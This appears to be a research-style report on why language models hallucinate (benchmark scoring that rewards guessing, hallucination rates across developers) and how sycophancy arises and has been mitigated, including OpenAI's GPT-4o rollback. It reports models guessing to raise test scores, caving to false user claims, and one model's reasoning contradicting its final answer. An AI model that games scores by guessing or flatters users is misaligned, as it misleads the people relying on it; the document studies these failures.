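Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from text, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a simple program could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else.

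Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but developers also want their models to do well on public tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the model's score.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses instead of declining to answer, it will make about 400 false statements. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers will still rank it higher for guessing, with a score of about 60% instead of 50%.

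Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score that answer below a passable one that contained an invented fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models that developers use in training. If these score confident answers above accurate ones, the language model learns to invent details.

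The proposed solution is to take points away for wrong answers. A test would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, answering raises the model's expected score only when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore gains by answering exactly when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

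With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) If a model is 80% confident, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. At 75%, answering and declining have the same average score.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this rule. They doubt that separate hallucination tests would change much while most other tests still reward guessing. They also want each test to state its threshold, because without one, it could be reasonable for a model either to guess or to decline to answer when unsure.

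### From 4% to 59%

Two months after that paper, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. They lose one point for a wrong answer, which is the penalty for t = 0.5, but the instructions don't include the threshold.

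One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 in the units requested. The grader would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as wrong, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed and got it wrong:

wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The share of all answers that are wrong depends on how much a model knows as well as on its hallucination rate. To convert the rates to wrong answers, the table assumes that every model answers 60% of questions correctly. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

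| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | 236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | 16 |

The models differ in accuracy, but the gap in wrong answers is still large. Per 1,000 questions, Carbon gave about 46 wrong answers and 580 correct ones, while Argon gave about 21 wrong and 480 correct. Opus 5.5's overall score implies about 173 wrong and 650 correct.

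Whether a model should guess depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The next table shows the scores recalculated with different penalties for wrong answers. It also adds Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The column for a one-point penalty shows the firm's own scores.

| Model | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
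|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best choice if mistakes matter little, and Argon is the best if they matter a great deal. With a three-point penalty for mistakes, both score about the same as Carbon. These results are approximate, since a model told about a heavier penalty might decline to answer more often, but a hospital and a quiz team could still reasonably choose different models.

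The rates also depend on the questions. When Artificial Analysis removed easy questions and corrected faulty ones in October 2026, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, barely changed. A ten-point difference between two models may therefore mean little, but a fifty-point difference is hard to dismiss. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a rate of 88% on the original test even though a Google model graded the answers, which is some evidence that the grader did not favour Google.

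### Open-weights models on the same test

The October results give only a minimum hallucination rate for the leading Chinese open-weights models. Artificial Analysis found that Carbon's 11% was the second-lowest rate of any model. By then, Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 for its general index, which includes this test. Their rates, and that of any Qwen model in the comparison, must therefore have been at least 11%. They could be nearly as low as Carbon's or higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so these results can't show whether open models as a group guess more than closed ones.

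In the 2025 results, open models varied in how often they hallucinated. Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored lower on knowledge than the leading models but also hallucinated relatively little. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on general ability but guessed often. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 had the same problem, with a hallucination rate of 81%.

Even a tiny model can have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, from a Chinese family of small open models, at 1% on an earlier version of its leaderboard. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But it shows that a developer can stop a model from guessing without a large budget or control of the servers.

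### Why the closed developers differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep these models closed, so openness can't explain the difference between 4% and 59%. A general commitment to safety doesn't explain it either. Earlier in 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 17%, even though xAI had some of the weakest safeguards against misuse and received an F from the Future of Life Institute.

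The rates have also changed too quickly to reflect a fixed company culture. In late 2025, GPT-5's rate was 81%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 88%, and Claude Opus 4.1's works out at about 49%. A year later, Anthropic's Opus line was still at about half, while OpenAI had fallen to 59% and Google to 11% with Carbon. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three had grown from 39 to 48 percentage points.

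Accuracy leaderboards help explain why guessing is so common, but not why Google's models now guess so much less, because Google faces the same leaderboards as OpenAI. The lack of legal pressure doesn't explain the difference either, since no law or court makes a high hallucination rate expensive for any of these developers.

Commercial choice is a better explanation. Google seems to have accepted fewer correct answers in return for fewer wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model answered 50% of the original questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 51%. Despite these different trade-offs, the two companies' models had almost the same overall scores, 42 and 43.

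Developers may also choose differently because their users differ. A programmer can run a model's code and see a bad guess fail, while a lawyer may not learn that a case is invented until a judge notices. A company that sells mainly to programmers therefore has less reason to discourage guessing. But Carbon ranked second to Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, so strong coding evidently doesn't require a high hallucination rate.

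In a chat, a confident answer can look better than an admission that the model doesn't know. The raters who compared early imitations of ChatGPT with the original often missed confident errors. That gives a developer a reason to tolerate guessing until its customers discover the harm it does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that as the best models become more alike in ability, competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness. If so, more developers should have reason to advertise a low hallucination rate.

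Google may instead have found a better training method that its rivals don't yet have. The test results are consistent with this, with a deliberate choice, or with both. A technical gap should shrink as researchers change jobs and publish their methods, but a gap that reflects commercial choices could last, because OpenAI could know how Google did it and still prefer a model that answers more questions.

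Reasoning effort, which a user or service can often adjust without retraining, may also affect hallucination rates. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Carbon's hallucination rate as 4% on medium effort, compared with the 11% it had reported for high effort in October. Longer reasoning may lead the model to attempt questions it would otherwise decline. Two companies using the same model at different effort settings could therefore see different rates.

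### Scoring since the 2025 paper

Testing firms have responded more visibly than developers to the argument for penalising wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason for penalising wrong answers in their test, which Artificial Analysis has since added to its main leaderboard. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of a model's overall score in the October 2026 version, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

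The hallucination rate counts for enough of the index to matter to a developer near the top. When the new index appeared, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point. If the index subtracts the hallucination rate from 100, cutting Opus 5.5's rate from 50% to 4% would add 2.3 points to its overall score. Anthropic would gain from the change unless it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 23 points.

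Kalai and colleagues called for the main tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning to stop giving a wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, moved in that direction when it worked with Artificial Analysis to revise a test of legal tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, work that meets every other requirement now receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The change penalizes hallucinations but doesn't reward a model for declining to answer.

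None of the leading developers appears to have announced that it now scores its main tests this way. A developer could have changed its training rewards without telling anyone, and Google's results would fit such a change. OpenAI's results are less encouraging, even though its researchers helped make the case for new scoring. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% on the revised test in October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released the following month, had a rate of 59%.

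## How remedies for sycophancy have spread

Users often enjoy flattery, whereas they dislike invented facts once they discover them. In one experiment, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. A developer that trains its model on users' approval can therefore raise satisfaction scores while making the model worse.

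### From approval to agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. If a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might discuss the poem as Plath's, even though it could name the right poet when asked.

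The researchers then examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. Raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's views, but they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on an answer's chance of being chosen.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify a small bias like this. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before the training, r(x, y) the reward for that answer, and λ the strength with which training pursues reward. In an idealised version of the process, the trained model gives the answer with probability

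π₀(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for accepting it and 0 for correcting it. With λ = 1, the trained model accepts the claim 54% of the time, and with λ = 2, 76%. If the model had accepted it only 1% of the time to begin with, the same training would raise the rate to about 3% or 7%. The damage therefore depends on what the model learned earlier as well as on the raters.

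Training before the preference stage may contribute more to sycophancy than most researchers assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

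On one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the sycophancy rate for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who traced much of OLMo 3's sycophancy to preference training. But in Yang and colleagues' test, the user's objections escalate to reasons and citations, so the model was already giving in most of the time.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They studied 13 versions of open models from different stages of training and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their earlier answers when the user merely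 objected, but all the models with later training abandoned correct answers more often. A developer that changes only its preference data might therefore make a model less likely to abandon correct answers when users object, without much reducing its deference to claims in the question.

### Rewards, examples and written rules

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. In the example above, subtracting one point from every answer that accepts a false claim would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that does this in general. Such a penalty is harder to apply outside a laboratory, because the developer needs to know which claims are false. Penalizing all agreement instead would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

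Developers can also choose different raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three sets of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the gap was 1.5 points. The contrast was largest for false claims about moral or personal matters. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

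Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on artificial examples also reduces sycophancy. Such an example might pair a user's confident but wrong sum with a polite correction. But Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues say in *FIGS* (2026) that no training-stage fix is established, because even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy.

Written rules define good behaviour for staff, and sometimes for the AI models that grade answers during training. They can backfire if they reward kindness carelessly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of rules, and on a matching set that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged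 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects, so kind-sounding rules won't necessarily do harm.

These mitigations all change a model's weights, but some of the pressure to agree comes from the service around the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by seven points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A company whose chatbot remembers its users may therefore need to withhold those memories from the model when a question calls for a frank answer. Someone who runs a downloaded model without such a memory avoids this problem.

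### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published two accounts of its sycophancy failure in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the failure to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with a more complicated explanation.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

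Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had been told to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and rarely to decide whether to launch. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update.

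OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The gap between policy and practice was apparently unplanned, since OpenAI researchers were studying related problems but had not yet turned that work into a test for new releases. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests to back them up.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had recognized the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night it reduced the harm without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

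OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first account, it had also promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. That could let users ask for a blunter chatbot, but OpenAI acknowledged in its second account that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

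### If OpenAI had published the weights

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer cannot roll back an open model such as gpt-oss-120b in this way. If OpenAI had published the April update's weights and then a correction, some people running the model would not have heard about the problem, and others might have preferred the flattering version.

OpenAI also noticed the fault quickly because it could see how people were using ChatGPT. A developer can't see how people use downloaded copies of its model, but it also doesn't receive from them the kind of thumbs-up ratings that helped cause the fault. Publishing weights therefore makes a sycophantic model harder to repair without making the developer more likely to train one.

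### Reports and results since the rollback

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the model's system card, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, an academic test based on requests for personal advice.

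The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets small developers run such tests without designing them. One AI model plays the user, and another scores the conversation for sycophancy and other behaviors.

Developers that reported sycophancy rates did not always reduce them. xAI reported a rate of 7% for Grok 4 in August 2025. Three months later, it reported 19% or 23% for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering.

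Models have improved on the simplest sycophancy tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran probes like those of Sharma and colleagues on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found 0% sycophancy in 22 of 24 results. The test was small, but its results differ strikingly from those for Claude 1.3.

Models do much worse in longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a stubborn user who challenged the tested model for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. Half the conversations were about false beliefs, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half were about stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up endorsing the user's view.

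| Model | Weights | False beliefs, within 5 turns | False beliefs, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start. Without those questions, the figures are 97%, 91%, 73% and 64%, so ignorance explains little of the result. Often the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position when its answer no longer did. DeepSeek's model kept its position on traffic lights until the twelfth turn, when its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a correction that never appeared in the answer.

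Few real users argue for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded all the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Even allowing for some errors, these rates are well above zero.

Reporting on sycophancy therefore seems to have spread faster than improvement, at least among leading closed developers, but it has not spread very far. Safety frameworks generally leave sycophancy out, and developers that publish a rate generally use their own tests, so customers can't compare the rates.

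### Open models of the same age and ability

Open models appear much more sycophantic than closed ones. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. If a model consistently called something good, such as cleaning up after a pet, they asked again as a user who preferred not to do it, and counted how often the model reversed its view. All eight closed models reversed their views at most 17.5% of the time, but only two of the nine open models had rates that low.

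But this comparison mixes openness with age and size. The closed models included some from 2026, while the open ones had at most 27 billion parameters and came from older families such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models were less sycophantic. Results for Google's open Gemma 2 show that openness alone explains little. The 2-billion-parameter version reversed its view 51.7% of the time, but the 9-billion version did so only 8.1% of the time, less than the 11% average for Google's closed Gemini models. Size doesn't explain everything either, since the Gemma 2 family's 30% average implies that the largest version reversed its view about 30% of the time, more often than the 9-billion version.

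Tang and colleagues' results come closer to a fair comparison, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is a recent and capable model. It did worse than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI but better than Google's. One model can't represent all open models, but its result gives no reason to think that publishing weights makes a model more sycophantic. The three closed developers' models differed from one another by more than DeepSeek's differed from the nearest of them.

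Such comparisons are rare partly because researchers often need open models. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) leaves out closed models because they don't reveal the probabilities its method requires. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which tests medical questions, also uses only open models, because hospitals' privacy rules favour systems that hospitals can run themselves and because closed services may change without notice. As a result, researchers know more about the causes of sycophancy in open models than in the closed models most people use.

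Sycophancy may also depend on how people access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek with the same prompts in their chat apps and through their programming interfaces. If the answers differ, testing a model through its programming interface can give misleading results about what ordinary users see. People who download DeepSeek's weights use a setup that differs even more from its app, because they choose their own instructions.

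### Tests that reward different behaviour

Some apparent differences between developers come from the tests. SycEval, which measures whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with factual errors and only 12 studied open praise of the user's abilities or character. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but who disagreed about which behaviours counted. A developer can therefore truthfully report progress on one kind of sycophancy while its model gets worse on another.

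ELEPHANT tests, among other things, whether a model sides with someone whom an online community judged to be in the wrong. It also counts emotional validation and indirect advice as signs of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues object that this penalises ordinary kindness. A model can tell a frustrated manager that it understands the frustration and still refuse to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. They therefore score honesty and emotional support separately, over ten-turn conversations. The eight models they tested tended either to give in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. A developer that trained only against ELEPHANT's score could make its model cold and dismissive while believing it had fixed the sycophancy.

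This also makes it harder to judge whether companies are converging. Two companies could both reduce sycophancy and become less alike, if one trains its model to stick to correct facts when users disagree and the other to stop praising bad poems.

### Why developers acted

Free tests alone can't explain OpenAI's change of practice. Sharma and colleagues published their test material in October 2023, and two of the five assistants they tested were OpenAI's. The research spread through the profession, but eighteen months later OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy. Free tools have probably made reporting easier for companies that already wanted to do it.

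The public embarrassment is a better explanation. Within a week of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised new tests, and it had specific evidence that its existing ones had failed, so it seems to have learned from its own accident. Other developers may have learned from it too, since any of them could have made the same mistake with thumbs-up ratings. But the main evidence for this is the timing of their reports, and some were already studying sycophancy.

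Legal pressure came too late to cause OpenAI's first reforms. State attorneys general wrote to developers in December 2025, after GPT-5 was in use. The lawsuits over users' deaths may do more to keep the reforms in place, particularly if the tests start to conflict with sales.

Reducing sycophancy can conflict with pleasing users. The people who tried the April update liked it, and Yang and colleagues note a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues doubt that companies will ever eliminate a behaviour that keeps customers engaged. OpenAI's rollback shows that a company will sometimes give up short-term approval, but OpenAI acted after the flattery had become obvious. Subtler flattery might please users for months without causing a scandal.

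Open-weights developers have a reason to make their models agreeable, even though they earn nothing directly from long conversations with downloaded models. They want to rank high on public leaderboards, and Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers even when the user was wrong. A developer that trains for those votes faces much the same temptation to flatter users as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up button.
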